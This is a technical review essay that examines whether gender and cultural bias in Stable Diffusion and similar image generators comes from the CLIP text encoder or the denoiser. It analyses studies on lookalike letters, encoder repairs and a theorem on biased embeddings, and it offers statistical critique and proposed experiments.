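With two groups of equal size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, so the first three CLIP values are close to the ceiling. The $p$-value is the share of all ways of dividing the fourteen words into two sevens that separate them at least as well as the true division. There are 3,432 ways, and one in 3,432 is 0.0003. For Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic, then, no other division did better than the true one. (The paper labels these results as coming from ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but an appendix names the smaller ViT-B/32 for its CLIP experiments.)

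The multilingual encoder, trained on text in a hundred languages, shows no significant association for any script. Struppek and colleagues suggest that multilingual training might prevent the effect. That's plausible, because an encoder trained on plenty of ordinary Greek text should be less likely to associate a Greek letter with Greece as a topic. But fourteen words are too few to establish that an association is absent, and for the African letters the gap between 1.07 and 0.40 could easily be noise. The test also covers only embeddings, not the images that a generator built on the multilingual encoder would produce.

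### Teaching the encoder to read lookalikes as Latin

For the repair, the team kept the original encoder $E$ as a teacher and trained a copy $E'$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z)\big)-\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z\in B_h}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\big).$$

Here $B$ and $B_h$ are batches of ordinary English prompts, $H$ is a set of five lookalikes for the letter "o", and $z\oplus h$ is the prompt $z$ with one "o" replaced by the lookalike $h$. The first term keeps the copy's embeddings of ordinary prompts close to those of the original encoder, which the denoiser was trained on. The second term pulls the embedding of a prompt with a lookalike toward that of its all-Latin version. Training took only 500 steps.

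The team then put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left the denoiser unchanged. This removed almost all of the Relative Bias for all five letters, although small effects remained in some cases, such as the African letter. General image quality hardly changed. The FID score, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.22.

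The success of this repair is unsurprising, since the denoiser receives the prompt only as an embedding. The case is strong because the same reasoning applies to a hypothetical system in which OpenAI's encoder had merged the lookalikes before Stable Diffusion's denoiser began training. The denoiser would then have received the same embedding for both prompts and could not have learned to distinguish them, whatever captions and pictures LAION contained. The encoder's distinction between the letters is therefore necessary for the effect, and the association test shows that this distinction already follows cultural lines.

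Struppek and colleagues call the text encoder the "root cause", which goes a little too far. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the interaction of the encoder and the denoiser. The denoiser supplies what each culture looks like. If its training pictures of Greece had shown only modern office blocks, a Greek letter would have produced office blocks, even with the same encoder and the same embedding. The denoiser may also have learned part of the link between letter and culture from LAION captions that contain Greek letters. To do so, it would only need the encoder to mark the letter as unusual. When the team added the difference between a non-Latin and a Latin letter to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt, the pictures shifted towards the matching culture. This shows that the denoiser responds to that difference, but not which network gave the difference its cultural meaning.

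An "o" with a dot below it, which occurs in Vietnamese and in the alphabets of several African languages, made DALL·E 2 draw Vietnamese motifs and Stable Diffusion draw African ones. Different denoisers could explain this, but so could different CLIP weights, since the two systems may use different versions of CLIP. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the effects were mostly smaller than in 1.x, and almost absent for the Cyrillic and African letters, but seemed stronger for the Korean one. The OpenCLIP model used to judge the images is not independent in that version, because the generator's own encoder is the same type of model.

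The repair also leaves the model's defaults for all-Latin prompts unchanged. A prompt with a Greek letter now produces the same kind of images as the all-Latin prompt, so any tendency to draw Western people and cities remains.

### Three places to repair an occupational skew

Those defaults are harder to correct. For a prompt with a lookalike character, the right embedding is clearly that of the same prompt in Latin letters. "A photo of a nurse" has no equivalent prompt that already produces the right mix of people, so researchers have to define the target by the images instead.

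Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their program generates a batch of images for an occupation, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. The program then works out which faces should change gender for the batch to match a target, here half men and half women, with as little change as possible. The loss penalises faces whose estimated gender differs from the one they should have. Further terms keep the new images similar to the old ones and the faces realistic. The program passes the error back through all the denoising steps and adjusts whichever component the experimenter chooses to train.

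The same loss can train different parts of the model, which makes the method useful for locating bias. The team trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, with 60 images each. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over occupations, so a score of 0.67 corresponds to a typical split of about 84 to 16.

| Retrained part | Gender bias | Similarity to original images (CLIP) | Similarity to original images (DINO) |
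|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five added prompt vectors | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The first three repairs scored nearly the same. With 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 because of sampling noise. The match between image and prompt stayed at 0.39 or 0.40 throughout.

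Retraining the U-Net scored best on similarity, but it degraded skin texture and made the U-Net better at producing faces that the classifier assigned to one gender while people would see the other. Its bias score of 0.22 may therefore understate its bias. Its similarity scores may also be misleadingly high, if some faces changed only enough to flip the classifier's label. Shen and colleagues recommend training the prompt vectors or the text encoder instead.

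This is good advice about where to make a repair, but the table is not evidence that the skew came from the encoder. A similar repair works in the U-Net. Training five vectors placed in front of the prompt also removed about as much of the bias as training the encoder did, and those vectors can't have caused the bias because they weren't in the original system.

### LightFair's embedding distances

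*LightFair* (2025) takes the opposite approach and defines the target by embeddings. Let $\mathbf t$ be the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "Photo portrait of a CEO". Let $\bar{\mathbf v}_m$ and $\bar{\mathbf v}_f$ be the average CLIP embeddings of images that Stable Diffusion draws for a male and for a female CEO. The measure of bias is

$$D=\big|\,s(\mathbf t,\bar{\mathbf v}_m)-s(\mathbf t,\bar{\mathbf v}_f)\,\big|,$$

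where $s$ is cosine distance. Across 80 occupations, with 500 images for each, a larger $D$ went with a stronger gender skew in the pictures.

The absolute value removes direction from this trend. An occupation whose text was nearer the images of men, but whose pictures mostly showed women, would still count as a success for the measure. The paper shows the expected direction for only two occupations, with "CEO" nearer the male images and "nurse" nearer the female ones. The averages $\bar{\mathbf v}_m$ and $\bar{\mathbf v}_f$ also come from pictures the denoiser generated, so $D$ is not purely a property of the encoder.

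For six occupations, *LightFair* finds a larger gap between male and female similarities among image embeddings than among text embeddings. It concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it. This analysis has the same weakness as the audit by Mandal and colleagues, because both compare text cosines with image cosines.

The paper gives another argument for starting with the encoder. It treats the embedding as unbiased when the prompt specifies a gender, and finds that the denoiser then shows little bias. But, as with the videos of Zhong and colleagues, output that matches an explicit gender word doesn't show where the bias is. Only an embedding that leaned toward neither gender could reveal whether the denoiser has a preference of its own.

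The repair retrains the encoder until the neutral prompt is equally far from the male and the female images, with extra terms that protect quality. A theorem in the paper states that equal distances are equivalent to equal numbers of men and women. The proof assumes that the chance of drawing gender $a$ depends on distance alone,

$$P(a)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_a^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $d_a$ is the distance from the prompt to gender $a$ and $\rho$ sets how fast the chance falls off. This rules out a denoiser with a preference of its own. If we allow one, and write $b$ for its strength, the log-odds of drawing a woman become

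$$\log\frac{P(f)}{P(m)}=\frac{d_m^2-d_f^2}{2\rho^2}+b,$$

and equal distances no longer give equal numbers unless $b=0$. The theorem thus assumes what an experiment on the source of the bias would have to find out.

### One repair for two different faults

The same formula shows why a successful repair doesn't reveal where the fault was. Suppose "male engineer" is at −1 on a line, "female engineer" is at +1, and the neutral prompt "engineer" is at $x$. Then $d_m^2-d_f^2=(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2=4x$, and the log-odds of a woman are $kx+b$ with $k=2/\rho^2$. Consider two invented generators with $k=5$. The first has a neutral encoder ($x=0$) and a denoiser biased towards men ($b<0$), while the second has an encoder biased towards men ($x<0$) and an unbiased denoiser ($b=0$).

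| | Skew in the denoiser | Skew in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Position of "engineer", $x$ | 0 | −0.4 |
| Denoiser's preference, $b$ | −2 | 0 |
| Log-odds of a woman | −2 | −2 |
| Women among the images | 12% | 12% |
| Position after a shift of +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Log-odds after the shift | 0 | 0 |
| Women after the shift | 50% | 50% |

The two generators produce the same share of women as each other, both before and after the repair. Both also follow explicit gender words, with women in at least 95% of images for "female engineer". But in the first generator, the encoder was neutral and the denoiser was biased towards men, so the repair offset that bias by making the encoder biased towards women.

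Shen and colleagues' loss depends on the finished images, so training with it would produce the shift of 0.4 in either case. The loss in *LightFair* depends on distances in CLIP's space, not on the numbers of men and women in the output. In the first generator, "engineer" is already at the midpoint, so training with this loss would leave it there and the images would stay at 12% women. This makes *LightFair*'s results more informative. Retraining the encoder reduced the imbalance between men and women from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. If the midpoint in CLIP's space is also neutral for the denoiser, the original embeddings did carry a lean that affected the images.

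That condition is very uncertain, for the same reasons that the zero point of any embedding probe is uncertain. *LightFair* also tuned settings by their effect on the skew of the images, so the image counts did have some influence. About 0.3 of the imbalance remained. This could come from the denoiser, or the training may have equalised the distances imperfectly. It could also come from the original encoder, which *LightFair* still uses for the first quarter of the sampling steps to protect image quality.

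Even if the encoder's vectors do contain a lean, the bias in the pictures may not have originated there, because the denoiser was trained with that encoder in place. If 12% of the engineers in its training pictures were women, a denoiser that fitted those pictures well would learn to draw women 12% of the time for "engineer", wherever the encoder put the word. It could do this with $b=0$ if the word were at −0.4, but would need $b=-2$ if the word were at 0. So training with a different encoder might have led to the same pictures, even though changing the encoder after training alters them. This does not apply to the lookalike letters, because no amount of training can teach a denoiser to separate two prompts that have the same embedding.

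A direct test would be to freeze the repaired encoder and continue training the denoiser on ordinary captioned images. If the original bias returned, the images would be enough to produce it even with an unbiased encoder. If it didn't return after long training, the evidence that the encoder is the source would be much stronger than it is now.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that leaves even the encoder's weights unchanged. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector with a small number of active features, on the text encoder's outputs for about 257,000 short biographies. For each profession, they subtracted the average features of women's biographies from those of men's. During generation, they subtract a small multiple of this difference from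 the encoder's vector for the profession. This reduced the gender skew for neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and the larger SDXL. But the biographies still contained names and pronouns, so the difference largely reflects explicit gender, and subtracting it shifts the vector towards women for every profession, including nursing. That shift could lower the average skew of a generator that draws too many men, whichever component caused the bias.

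### Localisation and editing in language models

Language-model researchers have more thoroughly tested the step from "the edit worked here" to "the behaviour is located here". In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores activations from a clean run at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers.

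Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last.

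Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by optimising the edits. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, small units that move information between words. They used simple classifiers to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. With a standard edit, those 16 heads did far better than random sets of 16. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the full result on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour.

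The analogy with image generators is loose, because layers and heads belong to one network and were trained together, whereas a text encoder and a U-Net are separate networks that learned from separate data. The same control still applies, so anyone who cites a successful edit to the encoder, or to cross-attention, as evidence of where a bias is located should also report how well an equally optimised edit works elsewhere. Shen and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 for occupational gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that editing the encoder worked as well as editing the U-Net.

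## Training a small generator on balanced images with biased word embeddings

Editing a finished generator can't show where its bias arose, partly because its denoiser has already adapted to the original embeddings. Training a new denoiser on balanced pictures avoids that problem. If half the nurses in the training pictures are men and the generator still draws mostly women, the skew can't come from an imbalance in the number of men and women in those pictures. Kuchlous and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. In theory, a denoiser that learned the balanced data perfectly would show no skew, so the result depends on how real denoisers fall short.

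### What a perfect denoiser would draw

The best possible denoiser, as noted earlier, averages over all the training pictures that fit what it receives. Given a noisy latent $z_t$ and an embedding $e$, its estimate of the clean latent $z_0$ is

$$D^*(z_t,t,e)=\mathbb E\big[z_0\mid z_t,\ \tau(y)=e\big],$$

*Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the conditional denoiser in the same way. A sampler needs the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image given the condition. The score can be computed from $D^*$ by simple arithmetic. *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) proves that a network that minimises the training loss gives the correct score for each condition.

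The embedding enters $D^*$ only through the condition $\tau(y)=e$, which selects the training captions that have that embedding. If every caption has a different embedding, this is the same as conditioning on the caption. We could move the vector for "nurse" very close to the one for "female nurse", or shuffle all the vectors at random, and the ideal denoiser would still generate the same distribution of images for each caption.

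This also answers Zhong and colleagues' argument that the encoder's bias is reinforced at every denoising step because the sampler supplies the same embedding each time. A perfect denoiser also received the embedding at every noise level during training, and its estimate at each step already reflects the right mix of pictures, so repeating the embedding does not by itself add bias. A high guidance scale can add bias, but only if the prompt already shifts the balance between men and women.

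An encoder can therefore bias the output in two ways. It can give different prompts the same embedding, so the denoiser cannot distinguish them, or it can give them similar embeddings, which an imperfectly trained denoiser may fail to separate.

Suppose 1,000 training pictures have the caption "nurse", half of them showing women, and 250 have the caption "female nurse". If the encoder merged the two captions by giving them the same embedding, the denoiser would learn from a single pool of 1,250 pictures, 750 of them of women, and 60% of the pictures generated for "nurse" would show women. Merging "nurse" with another balanced prompt would not cause this imbalance.

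Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, tested both halves of this argument in a setting unrelated to gender. They trained small generators from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a stated arrangement. Some used T5 embeddings, and others used a fixed random vector for each token plus a code for its position. The generators learned the task with either kind, even though the random vectors have no meaningful geometry. Without the position code, a prompt for a red square above a blue circle contains the same vectors as one for a blue circle above a red square, so the two prompts gave identical outputs and accuracy on arrangements dropped sharply.

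CLIP seldom gives different prompts identical vectors, but it sometimes comes close. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) collected pairs of captions that CLIP encodes similarly even though they describe different images. About 617,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, yielded 2.1 million such pairs, or roughly one in 90,000 of all possible pairs. A perfect denoiser would still distinguish the captions in each pair, because their vectors differ slightly, but whether a real one does has to be tested.

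### Real denoisers and nearby embeddings

A network trained on finitely many pictures for a limited time will usually respond to similar inputs in similar ways. If the embedding of "nurse" is close to that of "woman", some of what the network learned from pictures labelled "woman" may affect how it draws nurses. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) provides some evidence for this. Tokens with similar embeddings generally had similar cross-attention maps, meaning that the same regions of the image attended to them, although the correlation weakened over the denoising steps. *Accelerating Diffusion Model Training under Minimal Budgets* (2025) found that a generator trained on a small budget made better images when given both a learned class vector and a text embedding than when given only one. The text embedding places related classes close together, which probably helped because the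 denoiser hadn't had time to learn every class separately.

But a model can still tell classes apart when their conditioning vectors are close together. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six generators that draw any of 1,000 classes of object. The conditioning vectors for different classes had average cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.995, yet the models drew the right class. Most of the information was in a few of the 1,152 coordinates. Setting the eight largest to zero in one model raised its FID score from 7 to 524 (higher is worse), while removing the 448 smallest made almost no difference.

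These similarities look more extreme than they are, because each vector is the sum of a class vector and a code for the denoising step, and all classes share the second part. More importantly, the models learned their class vectors together with the denoiser, so training could adjust the differences between the vectors to make them easier for the denoiser to use. *Feature-guided score diffusion for sampling conditional densities* (2024) found that when a generator learns its own features, the squared distance between two classes' vectors tracks how different their images are. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is frozen, so training its denoiser can't change these distances. Still, Pham and colleagues' results show that we can't infer from a cosine of 0.97 between "nurse" and "female nurse" how similar the pictures will be.

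### The theorem of Kuchlous, Li and Wang

Kuchlous and colleagues turned the idea about nearby embeddings into a theorem about a trained generator. The theorem does not involve the training images.

Let $b$ be a neutral prompt such as "nurse", and let $a_1+b$ and $a_2+b$ be its female and male versions. Let $e(y)$ be the embedding of a prompt $y$, and let $p_y$ be the distribution of images the model generates for it. We call $b$ $\delta$-close to $a_1$ if $\lVert e(a_1+b)-e(b)\rVert\le\delta$.

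To compare distributions of images, the theorem uses the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The model is "representationally balanced" if, for each group $a_i$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b,\,p_{a_i+b})\le 1-v_i,\qquad v_i>0,$$

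where $v_i$ is the minimum share wanted for that group. If "nurse" gives an even mixture of the model's male and female nurses, both distances are ½, which meets the requirement for $v_1=v_2=\tfrac12$.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The score $s_t(x,e)$ is smooth in the embedding: $\lVert s_t(x,e)-s_t(x,e')\rVert\le L\lVert e-e'\rVert$ for some constant $L$.
- The groups look different: there is an $\varepsilon$, smaller than half the smallest $v_i$, for which $\mathrm{TV}(p_{a_1+b},p_{a_2+b})\ge 1-\varepsilon$.

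The model isn't balanced if "nurse" is $\delta$-close to "female nurse", where $\delta=\varepsilon/(\sqrt T L)$ and $T$ is the length of the denoising process. The proof has four steps.

1. Compare a sampling process for "nurse" with one for "female nurse". Both start from the same random noise and differ only in the embedding. A consequence of Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes, bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), another measure of how far apart two distributions are, by the accumulated difference between the scores:
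$$\mathrm{KL}\le\int_0^T\mathbb E\big\lVert s_t(x_t,e(b))-s_t(x_t,e(a_1+b))\big\rVert^2dt.$$
2. By the smoothness assumption, the integral is at most $TL^2\delta^2$.
3. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then gives $\mathrm{TV}(p_b,p_{a_1+b})\le\sqrt T L\delta=\varepsilon$. Pictures of "nurse" are nearly the same as pictures of "female nurse".
4. Male and female nurses are at least $1-\varepsilon$ apart, so by the triangle inequality "nurse" is at least $1-2\varepsilon$ from "male nurse". Since $2\varepsilon$ is less than every $v_i$, men fall short of their minimum share.

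The proof is correct, but the result depends mostly on $L$, a constant of the trained denoiser that can be large. For the perfect denoiser described above, trained on balanced pictures, the "nurse" distribution is ½ away from the "female nurse" distribution however close the two embeddings are. $L$ therefore has to grow as the embeddings approach each other, and the closeness condition is never met. The theorem is consistent with the argument about perfect denoisers because it applies only to denoisers too smooth to separate the two prompts.

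Kuchlous and colleagues prove that a generator can't be balanced if the embedding of "nurse" is extremely close to that of "female nurse", relative to the denoiser's smoothness. Their theorem doesn't rule out a balanced generator when "nurse" is merely closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". It therefore doesn't show that an unbiased embedding is necessary for a balanced generator, although they describe it that way.

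### Does CLIP place "nurse" close enough?

Nobody has measured $L$ for Stable Diffusion, which would seem to make the condition impossible to check. But $L$ cancels out. Steps 1 to 3 apply equally to the pair "male nurse" and "female nurse". Let $d_{mf}$ be the distance between their embeddings and $d_{bf}$ the distance from "nurse" to "female nurse". The assumptions and the closeness condition then require

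$$1-\varepsilon\le\sqrt{T/2}\,L\,d_{mf}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt T L\,d_{bf}\le\varepsilon,$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{d_{bf}}{d_{mf}}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2\,(1-\varepsilon)}<0.24.$$

The final bound holds because two groups can't both have a minimum share above one half, so $\varepsilon$ is below one quarter. This means the distance from "nurse" to "female nurse" must be less than about a quarter of the distance from "male nurse" to "female nurse".

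For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity $c$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2c}$. CLIP's similarities of 0.973 and 0.951 between "nurse" and its female and male versions become distances of 0.23 and 0.31. The paper also gives the similarity between "nurse" and the average of its two gendered versions, 0.974. From this we can recover the missing similarity $c_{mf}$ between "male nurse" and "female nurse":

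$$\frac{0.951+0.973}{\sqrt{2+2c_{mf}}}=0.974\quad\Rightarrow\quad c_{mf}\approx0.951,\quad d_{mf}\approx0.31.$$

The ratio is about 0.74, three times the limit. To meet the condition, the similarity between "nurse" and "female nurse" would have to be above 0.997. None of the other eleven occupations in the table qualifies either. Even if each one's male and female versions lay in exactly opposite directions from the neutral word, the lowest ratio would be 0.37, for "firefighter". (Step 3 gives away a factor of $\sqrt2$. Restoring it raises the limit to one third, which changes nothing.)

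So the theorem doesn't apply to these CLIP embeddings, whatever the values of $L$ and $T$. The embeddings could still bias the images, because the theorem covers only cases in which nearly every nurse comes out female, and a milder skew towards women could occur at much greater distances. Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness condition "an extremely strong requirement" and turn to an experiment.

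### Nurses, philosophers and persons

The experiment used word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, trained on news text. Kuchlous and colleagues found no thorough study of gender bias in CLIP's text embeddings, so they chose word2vec, whose gender bias earlier researchers had studied thoroughly. In these vectors, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", "philosopher" is closer to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both.

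Stable Diffusion generated the training pictures from separate prompts for male and female nurses, philosophers and generic people, with 6,000 pictures for each of the six groups. All the prompts asked for white people with black hair. Nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital, philosophers wore tweed in a library, and generic people wore grey shirts against a plain background. Within each occupation, the prompts for men and women differed little except in gender and hair length.

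The denoiser was a small U-Net that generated 64-by-64-pixel images. It had no cross-attention and received the word as 128 numbers, alongside another 128 for the noise level. Word2vec vectors have 300 numbers, so a random projection that approximately preserves distances compressed them to 128.

The model could take only one word at a time, so every picture appeared in training under three separate labels. A picture of a female nurse, for example, appeared under "woman", "nurse" and "person". The 36,000 pictures gave 108,000 picture-label pairs, including 24,000 for "woman" and 12,000 for "nurse", the latter split evenly between men and women. A perfect denoiser would therefore draw equal numbers of male and female nurses, but an imperfect one might draw too many women because the embedding of "nurse" is close to that of "woman".

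After training, the team generated pictures for the three neutral words. Many were low quality, and some contained no recognisable person. Two reviewers removed pictures that were low quality, showed the wrong occupation or left the person's gender unclear, and agreed on a gender for the rest.

| Prompt | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Pictures kept | Women among them | Standard errors from 50% |
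|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% | +2.0 |
| person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% | +0.1 |
| philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% | −1.2 |

(The last column is not in the paper. It divides each shift by $0.5/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures kept.)

The shifts go in the same direction as the bias in the embeddings, and Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that "biased embeddings alone can cause biased outputs". They are claiming that a biased encoder is enough to produce biased images when everything else is balanced, and this is the right kind of experiment to test that.

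### How much the result can bear

The samples are small. The nurses' shift just misses the conventional 5% significance threshold (an exact test gives a $p$-value of about 0.055), and the philosophers' shift alone could easily be chance. The best evidence is the difference between the two groups. The share of women is 15 points higher among nurses than among philosophers, with a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 28 points, so the effect could be trivial or large.

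That calculation accounts only for randomness in the pictures, which all came from one training run. If we use the earlier illustrative standard deviation of 4 points between runs and apply it to each word separately, the standard error of the gap rises to 8.6 points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. The real variation between runs is unknown.

The filtering is another weak point. The paper reports 170 generated pictures per word in its text but 200 in its results table. Either way, the published percentages must come from the filtered pictures, because they match 65 women out of 109 nurses, 70 out of 139 persons and 58 out of 130 philosophers. If the number was 170, the reviewers discarded 61 pictures of nurses, and the unfiltered set would have been evenly split if 41 of those showed men and 20 showed women. A tendency to discard blurry men wouldn't explain why the philosophers leaned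 male. But reviewers could tell the occupation from the scrubs or the library, so stereotypes may have influenced how they judged the gender of a blurry face.

The training images may not have been as balanced as they look, because "half men" means only that half came from prompts for men. If 5% of the prompts for a male nurse produced someone who looked like a woman, 52.5% of the nurse images would show women. Stable Diffusion may also draw female nurses more uniformly than male ones, and a small denoiser might learn the more uniform group better. Stable Diffusion's own stereotypes could therefore enter the new generator even if the counts were equal.

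It's also unclear how similar the compressed vectors were, because the table gives similarities for the original 300 numbers. A random projection to 128 numbers typically changes a cosine near 0.3 by about 0.08 in either direction. The errors for "man" and "woman" will partly cancel if their vectors are similar, but the lean of "philosopher" is only 0.11, so the remaining error could still change it noticeably.

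Finally, the paper doesn't report its guidance scale. By the arithmetic used earlier, a denoiser that would produce 53% women without guidance would produce about 60% at a scale of 3, so the encoder's effect on the denoiser could be smaller than the result suggests. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that sampling settings can raise or lower bias without changing the model's weights, so any repeat of the experiment has to hold these settings constant and report them.

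The result is weak evidence that a biased embedding can skew the output of a small, imperfectly trained denoiser. Such an effect would be reasonable to expect even without the experiment, though its size would be hard to guess. We also can't tell from the experiment how much CLIP contributes to bias in Stable Diffusion, which uses cross-attention and a different kind of embedding, and has a much larger denoiser trained on far more pictures.

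### A version that could settle it

The most useful addition would be to train the same generator on the same pictures with two vectors swapped, so that pictures of nurses are paired with the vector for "philosopher" and pictures of philosophers with the vector for "nurse". This would take little extra compute. If the vectors caused the skew, about 45% of the generated nurses and about 60% of the generated philosophers should be women. If the skew stays with the nurses, it came from the pictures or the reviewers. With 1,000 pictures per word, three runs of each version would be enough to detect the original gap of 15 points, if it is real and runs vary by 4 points. A third version with random vectors, like those of Wang and colleagues, would show how much the results for "nurse" and "philosopher" differ when the geometry carries no stereotype.

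Saving the model at several points in training would also help, because a count after one fixed amount of training can't distinguish a lasting bias from a temporary one. If the argument about perfect denoisers is right, a skew caused by nearby embeddings should fade as the denoiser learns to separate them. Timing may matter a good deal here, since two of the three labels on each picture of a nurse leave out gender. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), generators learned a concept more slowly when more of the training prompts left it out.

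To test CLIP itself, the experiment would need CLIP's full sequence of vectors, ordinary captions and dozens of occupations. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion's U-Net from scratch on 46 million LAION pairs at 256 by 256 pixels, changing only the text encoder and the layer that fits its vectors to the U-Net between runs. Each run took about seven days on 32 A100 processors, or some 5,400 processor-hours. At that rate, three runs for each of the four combinations of encoder (ordinary or balanced) and pictures (ordinary or balanced) would take about 65,000 hours, less than half of what CompVis reported for Stable Diffusion 1. Balancing the pictures and training the balanced encoder would add to that total.

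No one appears to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment by October 2026. Kuchlous and colleagues presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Roos and colleagues cite the paper but study the sampler. *LightFair* and Zhong and colleagues later claimed that bias starts in the text encoder, but their evidence comes from generators that other developers had already trained on unbalanced data.

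## Comparing Stable Diffusion's output with its training captions

LAION is public, so researchers can also compare a generator's images with the pictures its denoiser was trained on. In one comparison, men made up 82% of the mechanics in the training pictures and 98% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training share alone can't explain the extra 16 points, and CLIP is an obvious candidate for the cause. Two 2023 studies made this comparison across dozens of occupations and found gaps of different sizes.

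### Training pictures, CLIP and output side by side

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, looked for gender bias in LAION, CLIP and the images of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find training images for some 150 occupations, they used CLIP to score LAION's English images against prompts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", and kept the about 1.8 million images with a similarity above 0.27. They then generated 250 images per occupation from the same prompts and used the face classifier FairFace to label both sets as male or female.

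An occupation counted as "reflected" if the shares of women in LAION and in the generated images were within four points of each other. Otherwise, it counted as "amplified" if the generated share was farther from 50% and "mitigated" if it was closer. The bias was amplified for 56% of occupations, reflected for 22% and mitigated for 22%. Some of these classifications are due to noise, since with 250 images and a true share near 50%, a generator that copied LAION exactly would still differ by more than four points about one time in five. But noise alone would be unlikely to produce so many more amplified occupations than mitigated ones.

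Individual occupations went in every direction. Coaches were about as skewed in the output as in LAION, and designers were less skewed. Teachers were nearly balanced in LAION but not in the output, and aides switched from one majority to the other. (For firefighters, Friedrich and colleagues report a higher share of women in the output and call this a stronger bias, which makes no sense for a mostly male occupation. They probably meant a lower share.)

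The test for CLIP is the same kind of association test that Struppek and colleagues used for lookalike letters, but with pictures instead of words. It compares pictures of men and pictures of women by how much closer each group is to, say, pictures about science than to pictures about art.

| People compared | Topics compared | Pictures per group of people | $d$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Science, arts | 40 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
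| Men, women | Engineering, caregiving | 40 | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| White men, Black women | Science, arts | 3 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| White men, Black women | Engineering, caregiving | 3 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| White men, Black women | Career, family | 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The first three rows are reasonable evidence of a gender association, but the last three are based on only six photographs of people. There are only 20 ways to divide six pictures into two groups of three, so $p$ could not have gone below 0.05, however strong the association. These rows are too little evidence to conclude that race amplifies the gender bias.

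A bigger problem with using any of these rows to explain Stable Diffusion's output is that the test measures CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion contains only the text encoder. CLIP's training gives matching texts and images similar representations, so the text encoder probably has similar associations, but Friedrich and colleagues did not test it. They also tested broad fields rather than individual occupations, so we can't check whether the occupations with the strongest associations in CLIP are the ones that shifted most between LAION and the output.

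Their own attribution wavers. In the main text, they call it difficult to attribute the shift to any one component. In an appendix, they write that CLIP "can be attributed as a source for the bias shift" between LAION and Stable Diffusion. (The study appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in August 2024, as *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024).)

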